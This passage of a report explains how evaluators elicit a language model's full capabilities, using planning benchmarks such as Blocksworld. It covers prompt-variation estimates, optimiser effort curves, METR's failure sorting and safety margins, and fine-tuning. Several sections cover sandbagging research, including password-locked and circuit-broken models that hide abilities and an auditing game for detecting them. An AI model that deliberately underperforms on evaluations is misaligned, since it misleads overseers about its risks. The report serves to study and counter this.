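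The Code's elicitation requirements correspond closely to the two assumptions behind such a bound, one about search and the other about sandbagging. For search, a developer must use state-of-the-art methods and match both what the relevant misusers could do, at a minimum, and the tools and scaffolds the model is likely to be used with. For sandbagging, the developer's methods must minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluators. The Code gives prompt engineering, fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computation as examples, but sets no minimum number of prompts or size of search.

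The Code also requires developers to add a safety margin for under-elicitation, but doesn't specify how large it should be. Evaluation teams need enough time (the Code gives 20 working days as appropriate for most cases) and enough staff to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. They should also have access to a helpful-only version of the model if one exists. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must explain how it elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

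The Code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. But two low scores don't show that two models are equally limited. Qwen3 4B scored far below Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro under HELM's standard prompt, but a prompt that asked for reasoning almost closed the gap. The Code reduces the risk of wrongly exempting a model by applying its evaluation standards to the benchmarks, requiring a wide safety margin and excluding models with known differences that would materially raise the risk they pose.

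Companies' own policies vary much more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published policies of 12 developers. OpenAI scored 90% for justifying that its elicitation methods were thorough enough, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, and five companies scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for addressing how later training or better scaffolds might raise a model's ability. Microsoft was among the best on this point because its policy commits it to repeating its evaluations at least every six months, much as Redwood recommends.

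The grades cover companies' written policies, not what the companies did, and some of the policies have changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been at version 3.4 since July, now provides for regular risk reports and for outside experts to review them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the documents that eight developers had published about particular models. Anthropic reported using tools, extended reasoning and helpful-only versions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and revising prompts after studying failures. Google DeepMind reported giving Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI listed custom training, scaffolds and prompting for GPT-5 but did not specify which evaluations had used each one. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute found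 no mention of elicitation methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard these five developers tried to elicit their models' abilities, and have no basis for treating a low score as an upper bound.

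## How can evaluators estimate what further prompting would add?

An evaluator can't test every prompt, but can estimate how much a specified amount of extra work would add to a score. The method that takes the least work is to score many existing prompts and see how widely the scores vary. Methods that take more work include running a prompt optimiser with increasingly large budgets, or having people study the model's failures and try to fix them. The evaluator then has to add a safety margin for whatever nobody has tested.

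### Scoring many prompts

Suppose an evaluator has 60 prompts and 200 planning tasks. Running every prompt on every task takes 12,000 answers. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which needs only a small part of that grid. It gives each prompt a number θ for its quality and each task a number β for its difficulty, and assumes that:

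P(the model solves task j with prompt i) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. The evaluator runs a balanced sample of prompt-task pairs, fits the θ's and β's to the results, and uses the fitted values to predict the results for the remaining pairs. Suppose the model solved 24 of the 40 tasks it attempted with one prompt, and the formula predicts a 55% success rate on the other 160. The prompt's estimated score is then (24 + 0.55 × 160) / 200, or 56%.

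Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts from only as many answers as it takes to evaluate two prompts in full. The middle of the distribution took the fewest answers to estimate, while the top end, which matters most for an elicitation gap, took more. The researchers interpret the 95% quantile, the score that only the best 5% of prompts exceed, as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

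But the quantile only describes the kind of prompts in the pool. The MMLU prompts differed in formatting details such as dashes and colons. A hundred versions of PlanBench's official query that differed in the same way would still contain no advice on how to plan or lay out the answer, so even the best of them might score far below an expert's prompt. Within one subject, most of the 15 models scored about 10 points higher with their best MMLU prompt than with their worst, but no prompt was consistently good across models.

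Newer methods also help an evaluator decide how to divide a fixed number of answers among prompts. Suppose the true scores of different prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator wants to estimate their average from 600 answers. Running one prompt on 600 tasks gives a standard error of √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 points, where the 2 comes from the sample of tasks. Running ten prompts, each on a different set of 60 tasks, gives √(5²/10 + 2²), or 2.5 points.

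*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this idea to MMLU. Its method roughly halved the error at larger budgets because it collected the extra answers with new prompts once it had used every question. At the two smallest budgets, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the choice of prompt, contained the true accuracy only 91% and 93% of the time. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives another way to separate variation between prompts from variation between questions.

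Choosing the best prompt is harder than estimating an average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially with small evaluation budgets. It suggests ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the score minus an allowance for its uncertainty. If the allowance is one standard error, a prompt that scored 60% on 400 tasks (a bound of 58%) ranks above one that scored 62% on 50 tasks (a bound of 55%).

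### Plotting the score against effort

Scoring existing prompts doesn't show how much revising them would add. To estimate that, an evaluator can run a prompt optimiser with several budgets, each double the one before, and score the best prompt from each run on held-out tasks. If the last doubling added 4 points, the next will probably add a few more. If it added nothing, the model may still not have reached its limit.

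An optimiser's score can level off even when better prompts remain to be found. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on seven benchmarks, none about planning, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." With gpt-oss-20b as the task model, GEPA's average score stayed between 59.2% and 60.1% at all five budgets from 100 to 300 answers. But it rose to 64.3% with 350 answers, and the paper's own optimiser, BudgetAPO, reached 67.0% with only 150.

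GEPA plateaued because of how it uses its budget. On most of these benchmarks, it first scored the starting prompt on 300 tasks, which left nothing for a search when the budget was 300 answers or fewer. Across five task models, 86% of its runs with a budget of 250 answers returned the starting prompt unchanged. The comparison favours BudgetAPO, which Liu and colleagues designed for small budgets. On Gemma 4 31B, GEPA caught up when it had 1,000 answers.

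A plateau therefore shows only how much one optimiser can find with a particular writer model, starting prompt and settings. On PlanBench, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved its prompts by revising them, although Claude Opus 5 wrote far better ones. Singhal and colleagues also had several models revise the same ten prompts for the Enigmata puzzles. The trained RLPE writer raised the average score by 9.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 and Claude Opus 5 by 2.0. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.6 Sol or only Claude Opus 5 would have seen an almost flat curve and missed most of the gain that the RLPE writer achieved.

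Evaluators also can't solve this by using whichever method did best on an earlier benchmark, because the ranking can change. On JustLogic, a test of deductive reasoning, GEPA's prompt scored 65.5% and Claude Opus 5's averaged 55.4%, but on PlanBench Claude Opus 5's did better.

Some studies treat a plateau in scores as the model's own limit. In *VeRO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 optimised other agents by changing their prompts, tools and workflow. Scores on the reasoning benchmarks GPQA and MATH stayed flat as the optimisation budget rose from 2 to 32, which the paper attributes to the limits of the model being optimised. That is plausible for MATH, where the score started at 87%, but a different optimiser might have raised the GPQA score. On TAU-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service, the score rose from 41.2% to 52.8% and was still rising at the largest budget.

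*Less Is More* (2026) reports a "single-prompt ceiling" of about 71% to 79% for gpt-oss-120b on a set of formal reasoning problems, after tests of more than 45 prompts. Merging two good prompts gave a score near their average, which the paper presents as evidence of a structural limit. But this is weak evidence about prompts unlike those tested. The paper also reports that Gemma's score could vary from 50% to 85% depending on the model provider's configuration, a much wider range than that of the supposed ceiling.

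Even random sampling produces a curve that flattens. If the true scores of prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected best of k prompts is roughly μ + s√(2 ln k) for very large k, a standard result that *First Finish Search* (2025) uses in another context. More exact values for a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points are:

| Prompts sampled | Expected best true score |
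|---|---|
| 10 | 47.7% |
| 100 | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% |

Going from 900 to 1,000 prompts adds less than 0.2 points, but a user who samples ten times as many prompts can expect another 3 points, so a small recent gain doesn't mean the search has stopped working. These gains would hold up on new tasks, unlike scores that are inflated by picking a prompt that did well by chance.

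An evaluator could also fit a formula to the curve and extrapolate. *From Search to Research* (2026), a study of automated financial research, proposes a power law that levels off:

Q(b) = Q∞ − A / (b + b₀)^α

Here b is the budget, Q∞ is the plateau, and A and α set how much is left to gain and how quickly that amount shrinks. The offset b₀ is fixed in advance. Suppose b₀ is zero and an optimiser's prompts score 40%, 46% and 50% with budgets of 250, 500 and 1,000 answers. The gain per doubling fell from 6 points to 4, and if it keeps shrinking by a third each time, the plateau is 58%. If the last score had been 51%, the same calculation would give a plateau of 76%. A 1-point difference is well within the sampling error on 600 test tasks, so the evaluator can't tell these cases apart. The predicted gain from the next doubling changes much less, from 2.7 points in the first case to 4.2 in the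 second.

The same caution applies to curves for other kinds of effort. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and found that the point where scores levelled off varied with the benchmark, the model and the feedback it received. On one benchmark, when models received no feedback, the scores of five of the six had levelled off by the largest budget, but Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving.

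### Sorting the failures

An optimiser's curve doesn't show why the remaining answers are wrong. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines have evaluators read the failures on a development set and sort them into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any kind of task. Examples are software bugs, refusals and simple formatting errors.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help.
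- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks.

Take the Blocksworld task in which red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to put orange on red. Here are three ways to fail it:

| Failed answer | Type | What the evaluator does at test time |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is correct, but the model also wrote "pick up the orange block" while thinking aloud, and the grader counted that line as the first step | Spurious | Fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the answer as correct |
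| The model moves red to the table, then tries to pick up orange while yellow is still on top of it | Real | Leave it as a failure |
| The model checks every move at such length that it reaches its token limit before writing a plan | Trade-off | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count any that remain as real |

The third answer is a trade-off because telling the model to check less would help here but might cause mistakes on longer tasks. If the evaluator had accidentally set the token limit too low, METR would count the failure as a bug, and it always treats bugs as spurious failures.

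The evaluator keeps improving the prompt and scaffold on the development set until no spurious failures remain. The evaluator should also make a serious attempt to address real failures and trade-offs. This work can stop once every major type of failure has been dealt with, or once the five most important types have been fixed if new ones keep appearing. The evaluator uses the test set only after this work is done.

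Suppose a model then solves 60 of 100 test tasks, and the 40 failures consist of 12 spurious ones, 20 real ones and 8 trade-offs. If repairs fix all 12 spurious failures, the score rises to 72%. If they also fix the 8 trade-offs, it rises to 80%. Sorting the failures thus lets the evaluator quickly estimate what easy fixes would add, without having to find one prompt that fixes everything.

METR said that it had not tested whether the three types are natural categories or behave as expected, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Planning gives a reason to doubt the categories, because how an evaluator sorts failures depends partly on which fixes the evaluator knows. Bohnet and colleagues' critique prompt led Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct most of its faulty Blocksworld plans. Before anyone had tried that prompt, an evaluator could reasonably have classed most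 of the plans with illegal moves as real failures.

METR's partial answer is for the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally for another team to then try to improve it. METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might get lucky, so the evaluators only have to rule out known methods that would predictably produce a large gain. If the second team adds 6 points on fresh tasks, the first team's elicitation gap was at least about 6 points. A failure to add any points is reassuring only to the extent that the second team tried something different, because two teams that both run GEPA with the same writer model may well miss the same prompts.

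The guidelines also list warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the prompt fits the development tasks too closely. Many failures on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation is poor. In Blocksworld, for example, an evaluator should be suspicious if a model often fails with three blocks but succeeds with five.

### Setting a safety margin

In 2024, METR published a rough estimate of such a margin. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, such as writing small programs, repairing servers and answering research questions. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, scored 5%. OpenAI's June 2023 version scored 30% with the same basic scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%.

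The last 8 points were not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It noted that its estimates might be too low because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only in a limited way and left out many obvious techniques. But it had chosen the tasks partly because a similar agent could solve some of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

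Evaluators can use this to calculate a margin to add to a model's score. Suppose a model scores 40% on 600 planning tasks, and the developer has promised extra precautions above 55%. Allowing two standard errors for sampling adds 4 points, and METR's 8-point gain brings the total to 52%, below the threshold. But METR gave both of its scores a 95% interval of plus or minus 6 points. If their errors were independent, the true gain could be as high as about 16 points, which would bring the total to 60%, above the threshold. The developer's decision therefore depends on whether the margin uses METR's central estimate or the top of its range.

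More runs can reduce sampling error but not uncertainty about elicitation. Under METR's example protocol, if the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator should either repeat the tasks until the interval excludes it or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating the tasks until the result looks safe makes a safe result more likely to occur by chance, so the protocol requires a statistical correction for stopping early.

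A margin measured on one model may be badly wrong for another. An 8-point margin would have been far too small for gpt-oss-20b on PlanBench, where better prompts added 53 points, or for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where a better scaffold added 36 points at maximum effort. The right margin also depends on the starting score. Going from 30% to 38% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4. The same change in odds would take a model from 70% to 77%, but from 5% to only 7%. An evaluator should take the margin from the most similar model and task available and later check it against what users achieved, which is the kind of check METR recommends for its own projections.

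### Converting gains into training compute

Points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times a developer would have to multiply the training compute (the calculation used in training) to match the improvement from an enhancement such as a better prompt.

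Suppose a model family's planning score rises by 10 points each time training compute grows tenfold. A prompt that adds 7 points then raises the score as much as using 10^(7/10), or about five, times the compute. A prompt that adds 13 points is equivalent to about 20 times the compute. If tenfold compute added 30 points instead, the 7-point prompt would be equivalent to only 1.7 times the compute. Converting prompt gains into compute therefore requires a good estimate of how the score grows with compute, and is impossible if extra compute doesn't raise the score.

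Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of selecting among answers and training on generated data. Most improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. AISI cites research putting the gains at "between five and twenty times", but the largest gains in this review exceed that range.

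These numbers matter for deciding when to test again. METR's example protocol addresses whether a developer can safely build a model with four times the effective compute. If a new prompt improves performance as much as five times the compute would, users could get a bigger improvement from the existing model than that fourfold increase would bring, without any training.

The figures are a weak basis for a margin, though. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and their review predates models trained to reason at length. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, concluded that the data were too limited to forecast future gains well. It was also unclear how enhancements combine. If two enhancements each improve performance as much as five times the compute would, together they might match 25 times the compute, or only five times if both fix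 the same failures.

### A procedure for a planning benchmark

AISI's elicitation checklist covers much of what an evaluator should do. It includes choosing a type of analysis and a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of development. Evaluators should also fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought. They should record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. Since nobody can try every technique, evaluators need a stopping rule, such as a fixed budget.

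*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using a few tasks (2 to 5, for example) for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks, this split would leave only 120 to 180 for the final evaluation. The standard error would then be about 4 percentage points, which is too large to detect a small gain. A program generates these tasks, so the evaluator can make more.

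The plan below would suit a cheap task model. Its sizes are a suggestion rather than an established standard.

| Stage | Tasks | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read some answers and fix bugs | 5 exploratory tasks | a few dozen |
| Score 60 varied prompts on 40 tasks each | 200 of the tuning tasks | 2,400 |
| Run two optimisers three times each, with 2,000 answers per run | 500 tuning tasks | 12,000 |
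| Score the best prompt that each run had found after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 answers | 300 separate tasks for the effort curve | 5,400 |
| Have a second team try to beat the best prompt | the same tuning tasks | 5,000 |
| Compare the baseline with each team's chosen prompt | 1,000 test tasks | 3,000 |

The 60 prompts should come from several people and models. With 60 random draws from one source, the chance that at least one is among that source's best 5% is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The two optimisers should use different writer models, because a plateau may be due to the writer model's limits. The smallest budget on the curve is 500 answers, so that an optimiser like GEPA can get past its initial scoring. Neither team should see the test tasks until both have chosen their prompts.

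In Blocksworld, many small tasks are the same puzzle with the colours swapped, so the evaluator should also keep all copies of a puzzle in the same set. Otherwise, a solved example in the prompt could give away the answer to a test task.

The evaluator should report the baseline score and both teams' scores on the test tasks, with confidence intervals, along with the median and the top of the range for the 60 prompts. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports both the average and the maximum over several prompts. Readers also need the effort curve, the number of answers used and the types of failure that remained. The report should list the settings that could change the result, including the model version, provider, reasoning effort, token limit and grading rule. The International Network recommends recording every change to the prompt, including discarded changes, with the reason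 for each change and its effect.

In an invented example, a model scores 10% with the baseline prompt, 52% with the first team's prompt and 55% with the second team's. The last doubling of the optimisers' budget added 3 points. For a similar model tested a year earlier, users eventually found prompts that scored 8 points above the evaluators' best. The evaluator takes the larger of these two gains as the margin, adds 3 points for sampling error, and reports that the model can solve about 55% of such tasks now and that better prompts might raise this to 66%. This estimate covers only prompts, so an evaluator would need a separate margin for gains from tools or further training.

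## Can further training reveal planning ability that prompts miss?

Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. When researchers have deliberately hidden an ability in a model, training on a single worked example has sometimes restored it. But training can also teach a model something new, and the large gains from training on planning tasks seem to come mostly from this new learning.

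An evaluator who gets a low score with prompts can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompts were poor. Fine-tuning offers a second check that doesn't require finding the right words. The evaluator collects tasks with good answers, adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely, and tests the model on new tasks. Redwood Research's broad definition of fine-tuning also includes training only a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that takes the place of words in the input.

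If the trained model succeeds, the gain counts towards the elicitation gap as long as the set of methods includes training. But many users can write prompts and can't train the model. A better prompt might let them use an ability the model already has, but not one that only training can create.

### How revealing differs from teaching

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives working definitions of "exhibiting" and "possessing" a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well under the given prompt. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Under these definitions,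 training reveals an ability if the model already possessed it, and otherwise teaches it.

The number of examples a model needs can help show whether training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why with simple mathematical models. Suppose a model has already mastered 16 ways of responding to a question but doesn't know which one the evaluator wants. A single example that fits only one of them is enough to identify it. To learn a new skill with many parts, however, the model has to see every part. If a skill has 50 equally common parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all.

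Donoway and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a model has learned:

EDL = Σ (Lᵢ − L_final), summed over the training examples

EDL stands for excess description length. Lᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_final is its average loss on new examples after training. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Suppose the loss starts at 8 bits and ends at 1. If it drops to 1 right after the first example, EDL is 7 bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, EDL is about 3,500 bits, even though the final performance is the same.

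*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to real models on tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Another approach is to limit how many parameters training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. That few parameters can hardly store a new skill, so much of that gain probably came from abilities the models already had.

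A quick gain can mislead, though. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model usually learns the answer format before the skill, because the format is simple. On a planning test, the first few training examples might teach the model only to put one action on each line.

The other sign is whether the gain carries over to tasks unlike those used in training. Scores on those tasks should rise if training removes a general obstacle, such as a habit of giving poor answers on tests, but not if it teaches the procedure for one puzzle.

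### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out how well training reveals abilities, researchers need models whose true abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by hiding an ability behind a password. They trained a strong model on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained the password, the model learned to give good answers. When it didn't, the model learned to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password then shows what the model can do, and a method that never uses the password can be judged by how much of that ability it recovers:

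recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that raises the score to 46% has recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a page of code. Since an ability known to be present can still take hundreds of examples to recover, the number needed is only a rough sign of whether the model already had the ability.

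Training on demonstrations of some kinds of problem also recovered abilities on other kinds, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. Training worked poorly when the demonstrations came only from an area that the researchers had not locked.

Greenblatt and colleagues found three situations in which training recovered less:

- **Poor demonstrations.** When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own score with the password.
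- **Demonstrations the model couldn't imitate well.** On explaining faults in code, even the reference answers left a large gap. Answers in the locked model's own style closed it.
- **Rewards without demonstrations.** Here the model tried problems and learned from which answers were correct. This often worked, but it did badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

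The last problem depends heavily on the starting score. If a model solves 5% of tasks and makes eight independent attempts at a typical task, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. If it solves 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) extended this work with a second kind of locked model, which its creators made by "circuit-breaking", a form of training that disrupts a model's internal states. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on both kinds, using versions of a Mistral model before ("base") and after ("instruct") its training to follow instructions. These are the scores without the password:

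| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
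| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which sorts attention heads (components that pass information between words) into groups whose activity tends to vary together. It then picks the heads that lose the most connections within their group when the model underperforms, and trains only small adjustments to them.

Simple prompts beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models, the opposite of what an evaluator would expect from the 2024 results. The locks may have been easy to get around with prompts, a weakness Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledged in their own models. The fine-tuning may also have used too few examples, since Niyigaba and colleagues worked mainly with multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning results were also unstable, with scores from full fine-tuning of the password-locked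 base model varying by about 17 points either side of the average across five runs.

The best method also varied between models that hadn't been locked. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to answer MMLU questions wrongly, adding solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 64%. Solved examples lowered Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 16%, but full fine-tuning raised it to 68%. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially after a single run.

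### When ordinary models improve too

Real evaluators don't know in advance which models have hidden abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, recreated this problem as a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which showed certain abilities only when given a password. The other three were ordinary models, some with odd behaviors added to confuse the second team. That team had to work out which models had hidden abilities.

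Prompting did little to help the second team, which tried solved examples and 16 system prompts. One of the locked models, Cedar, improved less with them than two ordinary models did. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the team classified only one of the five models correctly.

The team then trained each model on a single transcript of Claude solving a task from the test in question. This restored Cedar's hidden performance on every test. The team ran out of time to try it on the other locked model, Oak, which underperformed only on a cybersecurity test. Later analysis showed that it would have worked on Oak too.

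But Oak's score rose by about 35 points after training and by only 13 with the password, which is a recovery of about 270% by the formula above. Most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock, such as better use of tools. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the researchers tested each model at several stages of training and kept the stage with the best score.

Ordinary models also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. A planning test with many near-identical tasks would have the same weakness.

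Transfer between tasks didn't distinguish models with hidden abilities from ordinary ones either. An ordinary model trained on one programming example gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems, as much as it gained from training on one of those problems. Oak, which had a hidden ability, showed almost no transfer to the cybersecurity test because its lock applied only to that test. Even with training, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

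Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing hidden underperformance may be easier than detecting it. This helps evaluators who only need a score close to the model's best, because the cause of the original low score doesn't matter to them.

### Training on planning tasks

Nobody has published a comparable test with a known answer for Blocksworld or Logistics, so the evidence there comes from studies that trained models to improve them. In *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) used conventional planning software to generate the shortest plan for each training task, then fine-tuned two models that were modest for their time. The Blocksworld training tasks had four blocks.

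| Training examples | GPT-3.5, Blocksworld | Llama 3 8B, Blocksworld | GPT-3.5, Logistics | Llama 3 8B, Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 43.9% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| 200 | 72.4% | 54.2% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| 400 | 81.9% | 67.6% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| 1,000 | 91.9% | 86.3% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| 4,000 | 96.5% | 99.3% | not tested | 94.7% |

Some of these figures are uncertain by several points because the paper reports different results for the same condition in different places. For example, Llama's Blocksworld score after 1,000 examples appears as both 86.3% and 91.3%.

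Li and colleagues write that fine-tuning "unlocks" planning capabilities, but they also attribute the low initial scores to a lack of planning tasks in the models' original training. That suggests fine-tuning taught the models to plan rather than revealing an ability they already had. The Logistics results fit the teaching explanation better, because a hundred examples barely helped and the scores then climbed steadily as the number of examples grew.

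The Blocksworld results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 gained 58 points from only 100 examples, so some of the gain may have come from ability it already had. Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain the gain, since Li and colleagues found that the plans themselves were wrong when the models failed before this training. But four-block tasks are also easy to memorize. If the goal fixes the position of every block, there are only 223 different puzzles once colours are ignored, so 1,000 random examples would include nearly all of them.

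Memorization can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-3.5 also got better at tasks larger than those it was trained on. After training on 1,000 four-block tasks, it solved 66% of five-block tasks and 34% of six-block tasks, up from about 1% and 0.4%. It had learned something general about Blocksworld, but the training could equally have taught it a new procedure or brought out an ability it already had.

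Two other results suggest that training taught the models a new skill rather than revealing an old one. The first is that varied examples worked better than random ones. With 100 tasks that Li and colleagues chose for variety, GPT-3.5 scored 71.7% on Blocksworld, about 10 points more than with random tasks. Llama did as well on five-block tasks with 7,500 varied examples as with 20,000 random ones. Variety should matter much more if a model has to see each part of a new skill than if one example can switch on a skill it already has.

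Second, training in one domain didn't help in the other. Models trained on 200 Blocksworld tasks solved at most 0.3% of Logistics tasks, and models trained on 400 Logistics tasks solved at most 3.1% of Blocksworld tasks. But the prompts also changed, which weakens these results as evidence against a general planning ability. The trained models received no solved example for the unfamiliar domain, and they may have learned to answer everything in the style of the domain they knew.

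Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained a more recent small model, Qwen3-4B, on 3,035 Blocksworld tasks with plans of up to 16 actions. Some of the 2,740 test tasks required much longer plans. They compared training on correct solutions alone with a method that also lets the model explore. In that method, the model proposes actions, a validator identifies the branches that fail, and the model trains on examples of returning to the last point from which it could still reach the goal.

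The untrained model solved none of the tasks. Training on correct solutions raised the score to 29.4%, and adding the failed branches raised it to 50.4%. The model trained only on correct solutions almost never went back to an earlier step, while the model also trained on failed branches did so about 4.5 times per task.

Going back helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only the second model solved, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as the extra practice.

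The 0% starting score is weak evidence of what Qwen3-4B could do with a good prompt. The model had to write one action at a time between special tags, and it went back to earlier steps about 114 times per task without finishing, so it may not have been able to use the format. The study reports no results for training on only a handful of examples, or for testing the Blocksworld-trained model in a second planning domain. Training used thousands of examples and the score still reached only 50%, so most of the gain probably came from teaching the model something new, but the experiment can't rule out that it had some of the ability from the start.

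### A clearer test for planning

An evaluator could better distinguish between training that reveals an existing ability and training that teaches a new one by training separate copies of a model on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 solved tasks. Each copy would then attempt new tasks of the same kind, larger tasks, obfuscated tasks and tasks from another domain, always with the same prompts. If performance improves sharply after one or four examples and the improvement carries over to the obfuscated tasks, that would suggest the model already had the ability, whereas if it improves slowly and only in one domain, that would suggest the training taught it.

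The test also needs a control for format. Researchers could train another set of copies on the model's own failed plans, written in the correct format. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar check and found that training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked model's score on two of four tasks. Only gains larger than the control's would count as evidence about planning.

The evaluator could also measure how many training examples it takes to reveal an ability a model already has. They would take a model that plans well, train it to plan well only when the prompt contains a password, then count the examples needed to restore its planning without the password. If four examples are enough for that model but the model under test needs 1,000, the training more likely taught it to plan than revealed an existing ability.

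Planning suits this kind of training because conventional software can supply correct plans and a validator can supply rewards. But the plans are only lists of actions, without the reasoning behind them. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt its own way of reasoning, and training it on bare plans might do the same. Rewards from a validator may therefore be safer than demonstrations for a reasoning model, provided it already solves a few of the tasks.

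### Why real hidden abilities may be harder to recover

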